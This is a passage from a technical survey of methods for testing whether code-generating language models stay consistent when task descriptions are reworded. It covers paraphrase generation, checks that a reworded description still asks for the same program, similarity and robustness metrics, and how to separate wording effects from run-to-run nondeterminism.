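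Mrkšić and colleagues offered a partial remedy in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016). Their method uses lists of known synonyms and antonyms to adjust finished vectors, moving synonyms together and antonyms apart. It takes less than two minutes on a laptop, but it separates only the antonyms it can learn about from the lists. Substitution can also go wrong with co-hyponyms, which are different things of the same general kind, such as "row" and "column" or "list" and "tuple", because they too appear in similar contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol* describes a classifier trained to tell Turkish synonyms, antonyms and co-hyponyms apart.

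Embeddings of whole texts have the same limitation. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for duplicates of benchmark tasks and had a language model judge a sample of the closest matches. The judging model classed only 60–85% of pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 as duplicates, even under a generous definition that included training items harder than the benchmark task. A tester who accepts every rewording above some similarity threshold will therefore accept some that describe a different program.

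### COCO: adding a detail the program already has

COCO, a method by Yan and colleagues, adds a sentence to the task description instead of rewording it. The model under test first writes a program from the original description. COCO then parses the program and extracts features at six levels: imported libraries, classes, methods, types of statement, types of expression and variables. A template turns a feature into a sentence, such as "The code is implemented with a for loop". Other templates state that something is absent, for instance that the code has no classes. COCO appends the sentence to the original description and runs the model again. The first program already meets the added requirement, so a robust model should produce a second program that does the same thing.

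For the task with magnitudes and signs, Copilot's first program contained a `for` loop and passed every test. When COCO added the sentence about the loop, Copilot wrote a program that multiplied the numbers themselves instead of their signs, so it returns −30 instead of −5 for `[2, -3]`. It still passed 70% of the tests because the two calculations agree on many lists, such as any list that contains a zero.

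COCO reports an inconsistency if the new program has a syntax error that the first one lacked, passes a different number of tests, or no longer contains the feature named in the added sentence. The researchers tested eight systems, ranging from a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters to Copilot and the ChatGPT of early 2023. They used HumanEval with an enlarged set of tests and 150 problems from APPS, a collection taken from programming-competition websites, and turned off random sampling. They compared COCO with PEGASUS and back-translation, after discarding the paraphrases that changed the task.

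| HumanEval tasks (of 164) with an inconsistency | COCO | Back-translation | PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 122 | 47 | 26 |
| ChatGPT | 73 | 37 | 24 |

Averaged over all the systems and both benchmarks, COCO exposed nearly six times as many inconsistencies as PEGASUS and about twice as many as back-translation.

Much of COCO's lead comes from the set-up. COCO builds several new instructions per task and counts the task if any one of them causes a failure, whereas each paraphraser had a single attempt. PEGASUS also had only about 70 usable HumanEval paraphrases after discarding, compared with about 145 for back-translation. Per usable paraphrase, PEGASUS exposed inconsistencies in Copilot slightly more often than back-translation did, at 37% against 32%. A fairer comparison with COCO uses just one of its added statements, that the code has no classes. This statement produced inconsistencies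 on 85 tasks for Copilot, compared with 47 for back-translation, but on only 28 for ChatGPT, compared with 37 for back-translation.

The statement about classes rules out almost nothing a model would have written, since hardly any HumanEval solution defines a class. Yet Copilot's results changed on half the tasks when it was added. Perhaps any extra sentence in that position would have had a similar effect. An irrelevant remark of the same length would have been a useful control.

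COCO's instructions are not strict paraphrases, because they narrow the set of acceptable programs. Any program with the right behaviour satisfies the original description, but the new one also requires a `for` loop. The model's first program satisfies both descriptions, so it is still reasonable to expect its second program to behave the same way. A failure shows that the model handles an added constraint badly, which is a different weakness from sensitivity to synonyms or word order. The added sentences also depend on each model's own first program, so two models seldom face the same test.

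Yan and colleagues also fine-tuned three open models on instructions of this kind. Inconsistencies fell from 128 to 59 for the larger GPT-2 model, from 113 to 82 for the smaller one and from 109 to 89 for CodeRL. They measured this with COCO's own templates, so the models may have adapted to those templates without becoming more consistent in general.

### Rewriting by hand, and how the methods compare

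For the Copilot study, Mastropaolo and colleagues also divided the 892 method descriptions among four of the researchers, who had an average of seven years of Java experience. Each read the original description and the method's code, then wrote a new description. In half of the cases, more than 70% of the words would have to change to restore the original. Seeing the code helps a writer interpret an unclear description correctly, but the writer can also easily mention something that only the code reveals, which gives the model more information than the original description did. Two researchers independently checked every automatic paraphrase, but the study relied on a single writer for each manual one.

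| Method | Amount of rewording | Typical errors | Control | Cost | Dependence on the model under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | Small; some texts return unchanged | Technical words in their everyday sense, damaged code names | Choice of language and translator | Two translations per text | None with a separate translator |
| PEGASUS | Large | Lost or invented conditions, text cut off at the length limit | Number of candidates | One run of a mid-sized model | None |
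| Instructed language model | Adjustable, from light to complete | Vague points settled by guesswork, shifted limits | High, through the instruction and later filters | One request for one or several versions | High if the same model writes and solves |
| Word substitution | Single words; sentence structure stays | Wrong sense (WordNet); opposites and related terms (embeddings) | Lists of protected words | Negligible | None |
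| COCO | None; adds a sentence | Narrows the set of acceptable programs | Choice of feature and template | About 1.6 milliseconds per instruction, after a first run of the model | Complete; uses the model's own program |
| Manual rewriting | Large | Details taken from the code, personal style | High | Hours of skilled work | None |

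## How often does a reworded description still ask for the same program?

Every method of rewording sometimes changes the task as well as the wording. A program that correctly follows such a paraphrase may fail the original tests, and the failure then looks like an effect of the phrasing. Testers therefore need to know what share of the paraphrases kept the original task. In published checks, that share ranged from under half to more than 97%, depending on the method, the texts and what the checkers counted as the same task.

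### The same set of acceptable programs

For a given signature and example calls, let A(d) be the set of all programs that satisfy a description d. A paraphrase d′ is equivalent to d if

A(d′) = A(d).

The consequences of a paraphrase depend on how A(d′) differs from A(d). Suppose the description is "return the words longer than four letters in alphabetical order". If a paraphrase drops "in alphabetical order", A(d′) is larger than A(d), and a model can follow the paraphrase correctly and still fail the original unit tests. If a paraphrase adds "using a for loop", A(d′) is smaller, as with COCO's added sentences, but the unit tests are still fair. If "longer than four letters" becomes "at least four letters", no program satisfies both versions, because they require different results for a list that contains "tree".

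Papers differ on which rewordings count as the same task. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which alters existing benchmarks such as HumanEval, accepts a change if it leaves the expected answer the same and removes no information needed to reach it. This criterion excludes the dropped ordering and the shifted limit but allows the `for` loop. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a method for finding rewordings that make a model answer wrongly, also requires that the two texts imply each other and that the new one add nothing, which comes close to A(d′) = A(d).

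Paul and colleagues deliberately set a looser standard for preserving meaning. Their word-embedding tool turned a request to replace one character with another into "replace a specified protagonist while another character". They allow such sentences because real users also choose wrong words, and they concede that testers can check the validity of the variants only informally. Their results therefore reflect how well models tolerate garbled requests as well as reworded ones.

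Nobody can list all the programs in A(d), so a judge looks for an input on which the two wordings would require different results. This works only if the judge knows what the original means. Suppose the original is "remove the duplicates from a list". One reader expects `[1, 2, 2, 3]` to become `[1, 2, 3]`, while another expects `[1, 3]` because both copies of 2 are duplicates. Given the paraphrase "keep one copy of each value", the first reader will call it the same task and the second a different one. Both understand the paraphrase correctly, but they disagree because they had interpreted the original differently. Disagreement between judges is therefore partly a sign of vague originals.

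Judges should see the example calls, because these can settle doubts about whether a paraphrase still asks for the same program. In the MBPP task `test_distinct`, the original sentence ended in a stray "are not", which back-translation removed. A strict judge who saw only the sentences might object that the paraphrase had chosen one of several readings, but the example calls under both versions allow only one.

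### Two judges and 892 Java comments

Mastropaolo and colleagues carried out the most direct check of paraphrases for code. Two of the researchers independently compared each automatic paraphrase with the original sentence from a Java method's comment, and a third resolved their disagreements.

| | PEGASUS | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 666 | 688 |
| Not equivalent | 225 | 104 |
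| Invalid (no new wording) | 1 | 100 |
| Equivalent, as a share of all 892 inputs | 74.7% | 77.1% |
| Equivalent, as a share of the paraphrases returned | 74.7% | 86.9% |
| First two judges disagreed | 11.9% | 16.5% |

Back-translation has two success rates because the 100 sentences that came back from French unchanged can be counted or left out. It gives a tester a usable paraphrase for 77% of all descriptions. Of the descriptions it actually reworded, 87% kept their meaning, and this is the rate that matters for false alarms. PEGASUS is 12 percentage points behind back-translation on this rate, whereas the two methods' rates for all inputs differ by only two points.

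PEGASUS does much worse on longer texts. On HumanEval, Yan and colleagues counted usable paraphrases for about 43% of the tasks with PEGASUS and 88% with back-translation.

The disagreements are substantial. The two judges differed on 131 back-translations, which is more than the 104 that ended up as non-equivalent, so the 87% depends heavily on the third judge. Raw agreement is also flattering, since two people who answer "equivalent" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

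κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The published figures allow a rough estimate if one assumes that each judge rejected paraphrases at the final rate. For back-translation, p_o is 0.835 and p_e about 0.772, so κ is only about 0.27. For PEGASUS it is about 0.68. Perhaps PEGASUS's errors are easier to agree on because a missing condition is more obvious than a slight shift in a familiar sentence.

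### What ReCode's 90% covers

For ReCode, Wang and colleagues showed five software engineers experienced in Python 100 pairs of original and altered prompts from MBPP and 50 from HumanEval. Each engineer rated the meaning as totally changed (0), slightly changed (0.5) or exactly preserved (1). The average rating was 0.92 on both benchmarks, and for 90% of the pairs at least three of the five engineers chose "exactly preserved". Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of the same correction for more than two raters) of 0.52. It was higher on HumanEval (0.66) than on MBPP (0.46), possibly because MBPP's one-sentence descriptions leave more unspecified.

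The 90% comes from pairs covering all of ReCode's roughly 30 kinds of change, not just back-translation. Some of these changes, such as adding a blank line to the code, cannot alter the task, so the rate for reworded descriptions alone may well be lower. If the researchers sampled the kinds evenly, only about five of the 150 pairs were back-translations.

For each kind of change, Wang and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between embeddings of the original and altered descriptions. Back-translations scored 0.91 on HumanEval and 0.95 on MBPP. The researchers took these scores as further evidence of quality, though they consider human ratings more reliable.

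Their other scores show that this measure tracks meaning only loosely. On HumanEval, descriptions with random typos scored 0.87, slightly below the 0.88 for synonym substitution, the tool that turned "string" into "chain", even though a typo rarely changes what the program should do. Capitalising two letters in the function name `intersperse` lowered the similarity to 0.21.

### How a high similarity score can hide a lost "not"

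An embedding model condenses a text into one vector, and texts about the same topic have vectors that are close together. "Return the words that contain a digit" and "return the words that do not contain a digit" have the same topic and nearly the same words, but no program satisfies both. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls this weakness negation blindness and notes that a common definition of semantic similarity is based mainly on topic. Changing a number has the same effect. Liang and colleagues give the example of "24 = 2p" and "24 = 3p", which look very similar but have different solutions for p.

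*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports similarity scores for changes to a long sentence about a scholarship programme, in which additional funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences gave 0.98, so no threshold can accept the harmless rewording and reject the negation in this case. The length of the sentence contributes to the problem, since one small word has little influence on the vector of a long text.

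Some studies nevertheless rely on similarity. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) took cosine similarities of 64–72% as confirmation that reworded mathematical statements had kept their meaning. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) compared similarity with human judgement, using reworded instructions that tell a language model how to grade texts. The embedding similarity between versions averaged 0.93, but annotators' ratings of whether two versions required the same task averaged 76 out of 100. The scales aren't directly comparable, but the human ratings leave some doubt about whether the versions required the same task, which the similarity score doesn't show.

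### Audits of paraphrases by language models

Language models seem to preserve meaning better than the older tools, although most recent audits cover questions or instructions rather than programming tasks. Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, audited 400 rewordings by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, of 200 mathematical and general-knowledge questions. The numbers differed from the original in 13 rewordings (3.25%), but the researchers judged the quantities equivalent in all 13, as with "10 years" for "a decade".

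A programmer might not accept all 13. In one, "triple digits" became "above 99". That change may be harmless in a word problem, but a program that accepts every number above 99 also accepts 1,000. The audit compared only numbers, so the 3.25% is not the overall rate of errors in meaning.

Singh and colleagues also found faults unrelated to numbers. Six rewordings broke off in mid-sentence. For 138 of the 200 questions, the paraphrasing model gave the same rewording twice instead of two different ones. Some rewordings included part of the solution. For example, a question about someone who had five pen pals and stopped writing to two of them became a question about "the remaining 3". The answer stays the same, but the model being tested has one less step to do. A task description that names the right algorithm would give a similar advantage.

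*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) accepted a paraphrase only if it contained exactly the same numbers as the original, and otherwise had the model try again. This check is easy to automate, but it would reject "10 years" as a paraphrase of "a decade" and accept "at least 10" as a paraphrase of "more than 10".

For *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three annotators judged the overall meaning of 328 reworded instructions for AI agents, a 5% sample of the set. They found that 319 (97.3%) still asked for the same task. The other nine had problems with word choice, but none changed the action or its goal. The annotators worked separately, finished before any agent ran, and did not know which answer would favour the benchmark, which guards against biased judgements. However, a description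 of a program often contains more conditions than an instruction with one action and one goal, so rewording it has more chances to lose one.

Faghih and colleagues had five annotators judge about 1,250 pairs of questions. The annotators agreed with the automatic filter on 92.4% of the pairs from GSM8K, a school-maths benchmark, and on 98.0% of those from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) gives 96.9% to 98.0% for 1,072 pairs. This is probably not independent confirmation, because the number of pairs for each of its three benchmarks matches that in Faghih and colleagues. The percentages also match if the GSM8K figure from Faghih and colleagues is replaced with the one they obtained using a stricter filter. All these percentages measure how often the annotators agreed with the filter, not with one another.

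Romanou and colleagues report the highest figure, with 99.8% of judged cases keeping all crucial information. That figure includes typos and spacing changes as well as paraphrases, and it is based on their more lenient criterion. The judging was largely done by a language model. GPT-4o both wrote the paraphrases and served as the model judge for them.

### Language models as judges of equivalence

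Liang and colleagues report that language models and human annotators agreed strongly when evaluating the study's rewordings. But overall agreement doesn't distinguish wrongly rejected paraphrases, which only reduce the tester's data, from wrongly accepted ones, which can produce false alarms. A search for rewordings that make a model fail is especially prone to false alarms, because it tends to select any that changed the question's meaning but were accepted by the checker.

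A model's verdict on a paraphrase can also depend on how the tester words the instructions. Subasic and colleagues had five language models grade texts under five wordings of the same instructions. Agreement across the wordings, measured by Fleiss' kappa, averaged 0.40, compared with 0.89 when the researchers repeated identical instructions. Agreement was 0.39 on the task closest to checking paraphrases, rating how far the content of two texts matched. Human annotators given the reworded instructions reached 0.80.

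When Faghih and colleagues added a second judge and kept only the GSM8K paraphrases that both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 accepted, agreement with the human annotators rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%. The stricter filter also reduced the models' apparent sensitivity to wording, measured as the share of questions for which a model's answer to the original wording differed from its majority answer across all wordings. This share fell by about a third for GPT-4.1 (from 3.1% to 2.0%) and by almost half for GPT-4.1-mini (from 2.7% to 1.4%), but only slightly for the weaker Llama 3 8B (from 13.7% to 13.1%). Some of the discarded paraphrases may have been valid but difficult, so changes in meaning may not explain the whole fall.

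### How many alarms are false?

A hypothetical calculation shows why strong models are affected more. Suppose a tester back-translates descriptions and uses all 1,000 changed versions without checking them. Assume that 13% are invalid, as in the Copilot study, that every invalid paraphrase changes the model's output, and that 40% of the valid ones do.

| Hypothetical case | Paraphrases | Output changes |
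|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 130 | 130 |
| Valid | 870 | 348 |
| Total | 1,000 | 478 |

The tester sees a change in 47.8% of cases, although the true rate for valid paraphrases is 40%. Of the 478 alarms, 130 are false, or about 27%. In general, if i is the invalid share and v the share of valid paraphrases that change the output, the false share of the alarms is

i / (i + (1 − i) · v).

For a steadier model with v = 5%, 75% of the alarms from the same paraphrases would be false. Even if only 3% of the paraphrases were invalid, 38% of the alarms would be false. A steadier model may therefore need a much stricter check that its paraphrases are valid.

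The original calculation assumes that invalid paraphrases always change the output. This is pessimistic, because example calls may still lead the model to the right program. If only half of the invalid paraphrases changed the output, about 16% of the alarms would be false. Mastropaolo and colleagues removed the paraphrases they judged invalid before testing Copilot, so the calculation applies to testers who skip that step.

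Worst-case robustness is especially sensitive to invalid paraphrases, since just one can make a task count as unsolved. If each paraphrase has a 3% chance of being invalid, independently of the others, the chance that a set contains at least one invalid paraphrase is 14% for a set of five and 46% for a set of 20.

### A screening procedure

These results suggest the following order of work for a tester:

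1. Before rewording anything, have two people read each original prompt, including the signature and example calls, and note what it requires for limits, ordering, ties and empty inputs. Clarify or set aside the tasks on which they differ.
2. After rewording, remove unchanged, repeated and cut-off paraphrases, and report how many there were.
3. Automatically compare numbers, negations, code names and phrases such as "at least" in the two versions. Treat a difference as a reason to look more closely, because some differences are harmless.
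4. Ask a language model that neither wrote the paraphrases nor is under test to name an input for which the two wordings require different results. A person can check a concrete input more easily than a yes or no. Repeat the request in several wordings.
5. Have two people judge the remaining pairs independently and a third decide conflicts, without seeing the generated programs. If there are too many pairs, judge a random sample and report its size and the rate of disagreement.
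6. After the test, have people recheck every paraphrase that caused a flip, mixed with a random sample of those that didn't, without telling them which is which. Invalid paraphrases tend to collect among the flips, so this is where an hour of reading finds the most errors. The random sample is needed because removing errors only from the flips would make the model look steadier than it is.

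## How is a change in the output measured and told apart from chance?

A tester gives the model two wordings of the same request and compares the programs it writes. The measures range from comparing the programs' text to running both on the same inputs. No measure alone is enough to tell whether the wording caused a difference, because a model can also write different programs for an identical request.

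### Comparing programs as text

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list `xs`. One model output might be `return max(xs)`, and another might be this loop:

```
best = xs[0]
for x in xs:
    if x > best:
        best = x
return best
```

Both return the same number for every list that isn't empty. Exact match, the simplest measure, still counts them as different, as it would if only a variable name had changed. So the share of outputs whose text changed is only an upper limit on the share whose behaviour changed.

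A finer measure counts edits. Mastropaolo and colleagues used the normalised token-level Levenshtein distance,

NTLev(a, b) = TLev(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|),

where TLev is the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn program a into program b, and |a| and |b| are their lengths in tokens. The loop has 21 tokens and the one-line program has 5. Turning one into the other takes 20 edits, so their distance is 20/21, or 0.95. Now suppose a model begins the loop with `best = 0` instead of `best = xs[0]`. This version is only three deletions away from the correct loop, a distance of 3/21, or 0.14, but it returns 0 for `[-5, -2]`, where the answer should be −2. The measure rates two equivalent programs as almost entirely different and a faulty program as close to a correct one.

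Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, tried to bring the measure closer to what code does. They combined four scores:

CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · BLEU_weight + γ · Match_ast + δ · Match_df

BLEU counts the short token sequences that two programs share. BLEU_weight does the same but gives keywords such as `return` five times the weight of other tokens. Match_ast compares abstract syntax trees, which represent a program's nested structure, and ignores names. Match_df compares data flow, meaning which variable each value comes from. The Greek letters are weights, each 0.25 in the paper's worked examples.

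One of those examples shows why the last term is needed. Two functions are supposed to calculate the mean of an array and differ only in whether they return `x` or `y`. Their BLEU score is 95.47 out of 100 and their syntax trees match completely, so only the data flow distinguishes them. CodeBLEU matched programmers' ratings more closely than BLEU did, but it can't detect every small change that breaks a program. In the `test_distinct` case, InCoder-6B replaced `==` with `!=`, which reversed every answer but left the data flow unchanged.

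Another measure uses only the syntax tree. TSED, short for Tree Similarity of Edit Distance, finds the lowest total cost Δ of deleting, inserting and renaming nodes to turn one tree into the other, and divides it by N, the number of nodes in the larger tree:

TSED = max(1 − Δ/N, 0)

A TSED score of 1 means the two syntax trees are identical. In *Revisiting Code Similarity Evaluation with Abstract Syntax Tree Edit Distance*, Song, Lothritz and colleagues (2024) tested how well the score predicts behaviour. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write programs in six languages and compared each program with a reference solution. They then looked for the TSED threshold that best separated programs with the same execution results from the rest. The resulting classifications were correct for between 53% (Ruby) and 68% (Kotlin) of the programs.

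In Python the verdicts were right 61% of the time, but 68% of the programs matched the reference when executed, so calling every program a match would have been right more often. The same is true of every other language tested except Kotlin. The average TSED in Python was only 0.19, so most programs with the right behaviour had a very different structure from the reference.

In *Code Roulette*, Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2025) chose TSED, a structural measure, because developers have to review and maintain the code they get, and a very different implementation affects that work even if it behaves the same. They state that the score does not measure behaviour.

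### Comparing what programs do

The tester compares the programs' behaviour by running both on the same inputs. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional similarity, which is the expected share of tests on which the outputs agree, from functional equivalence, which requires agreement on all of them.

No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. For any program P, we can write a function f(n) that runs P for n steps and returns 1 if P has finished and 0 otherwise, and a function g(n) that always returns 0. The two functions are equivalent exactly when P never finishes, so an algorithm that could check every pair could also determine whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Equivalence can often be proved for a particular pair, such as the two correct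 ways of finding a maximum, but a tester with thousands of generated programs has to rely on a finite number of tests.

Tests can miss faults even when they run all of the code. The input `[1, 3, 2]` executes every line of the faulty loop that starts from 0, and the loop still returns the correct answer, 3. Only a list of negative numbers exposes the fault. Mastropaolo and colleagues used only methods whose tests ran at least 75% of the statements, which doesn't rule out such faults. If two programs disagree on a share p of all inputs, the chance that m random tests all miss the disagreement is (1 − p)^m, which is 37% for p = 1% and m = 100. People who write tests by hand do better than random testing by choosing unusual inputs.

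Conversely, inputs that the description doesn't cover can make a strict comparison report differences that don't matter. For an empty list, `max(xs)` and the correct loop both stop with an error, but the errors differ. A strict comparison would report this difference, which matters only if the description covers empty lists.

Menet and colleagues also show that the share of matching outputs is a much steadier statistic than a verdict of "equivalent" or "different". If two programs agree on 90% of possible inputs and are compared on ten random tests, the share of matches will usually be 0.8, 0.9 or 1. The verdict will be "equivalent" in about 35% of attempts and "different" in the rest, depending on which inputs the tester draws. They prove that with m independent test suites, the signal-to-noise ratio (the squared mean of an estimate divided by its variance) of the share is at least m² times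 that of the verdict. Their aim was to choose the best of several generated programs. A paraphrase test still needs the strict verdict, since a program that fails on one input in ten is incorrect, but the share can be reported as well with no extra work.

### Robust Pass, Robust Drop and Robust Relative

Most studies reduce the test results to pass@1 for each wording. This can hide flips, because a model can reach the same average by solving different tasks. In the invented results below, a model gets ten tasks, each in its original wording and three paraphrases, and writes one program for each version.

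| Task | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 3 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 4 | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| 5 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 6 | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| 7 | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| 8 | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| 9 | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| 10 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
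| pass@1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The averages suggest that wording makes no difference, yet the result changes with the wording for six of the ten tasks.

For ReCode, Wang and colleagues defined three scores that reveal such changes. With s paraphrases for each of N tasks and one program per wording, they are:

Robust Pass: RP_s@1 = (tasks solved under all s paraphrases) / N

Robust Drop: RD_s@1 = (pass@1 − RP_s@1) / pass@1

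Robust Relative: RR_s@1 = (L + G) / N

In these formulas, pass@1 refers to the original wording. L is the number of tasks the model solves in the original wording but fails under at least one paraphrase, and G is the number it fails in the original wording but solves under at least one paraphrase.

In the invented results, the model solves tasks 1, 2 and 3 under all three paraphrases, so Robust Pass is 3/10, or 30%. Robust Drop is (60 − 30)/60, or 50%. Tasks 4, 5 and 6 count towards L and tasks 7, 8 and 9 towards G, so Robust Relative is 6/10, or 60%. When a tester draws n programs per wording, Robust Pass uses the usual pass@k formula, except that c is the number of the n rounds in which the programs for all s paraphrases pass.

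Wang and colleagues recommend reporting all three scores. Robust Relative means little without Robust Pass, because a model that fails every task under every wording gets a perfect Robust Relative of 0%. Robust Drop can hide flips, because gains may cancel losses. In the invented results, for example, Robust Drop is 0% with paraphrase 1 alone, although the model loses task 6 and gains task 7.

All three scores also depend on the number of paraphrases:

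| Paraphrases used | Robust Pass | Robust Drop | Robust Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| 1 and 2 | 40% | 33% | 40% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 30% | 50% | 60% |

Adding a paraphrase can lower a model's Robust Pass but never raise it. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of altered versions per task from one to ten on the open model CodeGen-16B-mono, the measured drops kept growing, especially for changes to docstrings and code syntax. They settled on five versions as a compromise between the strength of the test and the computing needed. So if one model has a Robust Pass of 30% over three wordings and another has 20% over ten, the scores don't show which model is steadier. A fair comparison uses the same number of wordings for both, for instance by averaging the second model's score over random subsets of three.

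A worst-case score, which counts a task as solved only if the model succeeds under every wording, falls as wordings are added even if wording has no effect. Suppose a model solves a task in 90% of its attempts, however the tester words it. The chance that it succeeds under all five of five wordings is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and under all 20 of 20 wordings it is 12%. Submitting the original description five times and applying the same all-or-nothing rule would also give 59%, so that is the baseline for the five-paraphrase score.

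### Why identical requests give different programs

A language model normally draws each token at random from its probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours more likely tokens. At temperature zero, the model picks the most likely token at each step (greedy decoding), so the same description should produce the same program every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

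*An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that ChatGPT's programs varied less at temperature zero than at the default of one, but still varied. Paleyes and colleagues sent each request five times at temperature zero. The programs that GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote for an unchanged description had an average similarity (TSED) of about 0.9. On 22 open-ended tasks that the researchers wrote, the average for unchanged descriptions was only 0.7. A similarity of 0.7 between the programs for two paraphrases of such a task would therefore not be evidence that the wording had an effect.

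The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. From left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.00 + 0.008, which rounds to 1.01.

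A difference of that kind affects the text only when two tokens are almost equally probable. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. On one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another run of the same prompt, "have" was slightly more probable, at 46.65% to 46.64% for "know", and the two answers diverged from that point.

The order of the additions changes mostly because of other traffic on the server. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a graphics processor (GPU) gives exactly the same result when it repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times, so rounding and parallel processing can't be the whole explanation. But a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the processor splits up its sums. Batch size varies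 unpredictably with the load on the server, according to a passage from the analysis quoted by Willison (2025). LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a remedy that replaces the affected operations with versions that add in the same order for every batch size. The problem persists in ordinary use, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists code generation among the tasks affected.

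Yuan and colleagues measured the size of the effect by running four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One of their benchmarks was the easy problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. The figures in the table are standard deviations across the 12 combinations. BF16 is a common 16-bit number format with low precision, and FP32 is a 32-bit format.

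| Model | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP32 (points) | Answer length, BF16 (tokens) | Answer length, FP32 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 1.67 | 0.37 | 5,508 | 263 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 2.31 | 0.29 | 4,733 | 106 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.25 | 31 | 0.5 |

The reasoning models write long working notes before they answer, so one changed token early on can change thousands of later ones. All four models are small, and the figures may not carry over to larger ones. The figures also understate how many answers flip between right and wrong, because gains and losses cancel out in the accuracy. Even so, if a reasoning model's pass@1 falls by two points after a paraphrase, a change in server load could easily explain the whole drop.

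A tester who runs an open model can remove most of this noise by using FP32, and on fixed hardware can make the output repeatable by using operations that don't depend on batch size. Identical requests then give identical programs, but *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) warns that this doesn't make the programs correct. Trivial changes to the prompt can also still alter them. When two tokens are nearly tied, any change, even an extra space at the end, can affect which one the model picks. In a fully repeatable set-up, the changed text causes every flip, but the new wording may matter no more than an extra space would. A tester can control for this by making a similarly meaningless edit to each description and counting the flips it causes.

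### Subtracting the rerun baseline

When repeated requests do vary, the tester can measure the variation and subtract it:

excess effect = change rate between wordings − change rate between reruns of the same wording

Suppose a tester generates three programs for each of 200 tasks, two from the original description and one from a paraphrase. The pass-or-fail result differs between the original and the paraphrase on 34 tasks (17%) and between the two runs of the original on 14 tasks (7%), so the excess effect is 10 percentage points. Without the second run of the original, the tester would have attributed all 17 percentage points to the change in wording.

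*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) applied this subtraction to 25 language models used to judge other texts. The judges received 880 items, each with two differently worded instructions and with an instruction repeated unchanged. When rating the coherence of summaries, a Claude Haiku model gave different ratings under the two wordings for 20.8% of items, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so for 38.4%. When the instruction was repeated unchanged, Haiku still gave different ratings for 0.2% of items and DeepSeek for 33.0%. The excess was therefore 20.6 percentage points for Haiku but only 5.4 for DeepSeek, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

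That doesn't prove that DeepSeek is insensitive to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that if a model's answers already vary when the wording stays the same, rewording may not lower their agreement much further. In a pilot, one wrongly set parameter made a judge so noisy that the entire effect disappeared, and nothing in the output showed the mistake. They therefore draw no conclusions about a judge on any task where its agreement with itself is below 90%.

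Suppose a model solves a programming task in 50% of its runs under the original wording and in 90% under a paraphrase. Two runs of the original give different results half the time. A run of the original and a run of the paraphrase also give different results half the time, since 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. The excess effect is therefore zero, even though the paraphrase raised the pass rate by 40 points.

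It helps to rerun the paraphrase as well and subtract the average of the two baselines. The expected excess on a task with pass rates q₁ and q₂ is then (q₁ − q₂)², which can't be negative and is 0.16 in this case. But small shifts nearly vanish, since a 10-point change in the pass rate yields an excess of only one point. Drawing many programs per wording and comparing the pass rates directly is more informative. With 20 programs per wording, the standard errors of the two rates in the example are about 11 and 7 points, so a gap of 40 points would be clear on a single task, but a gap of 10 would not.

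The same logic applies to benchmarks with other kinds of output. *PRISM* (2026), which evaluates language models as reviewers of scientific papers, reran its original prompts on 30 papers to establish a noise floor. It then compared that noise floor with the changes seen after paraphrasing the prompts and, separately, after removing their examples. Testing the two separately prevents the effect of lost information from being mistaken for an effect of wording.

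### Tests and intervals

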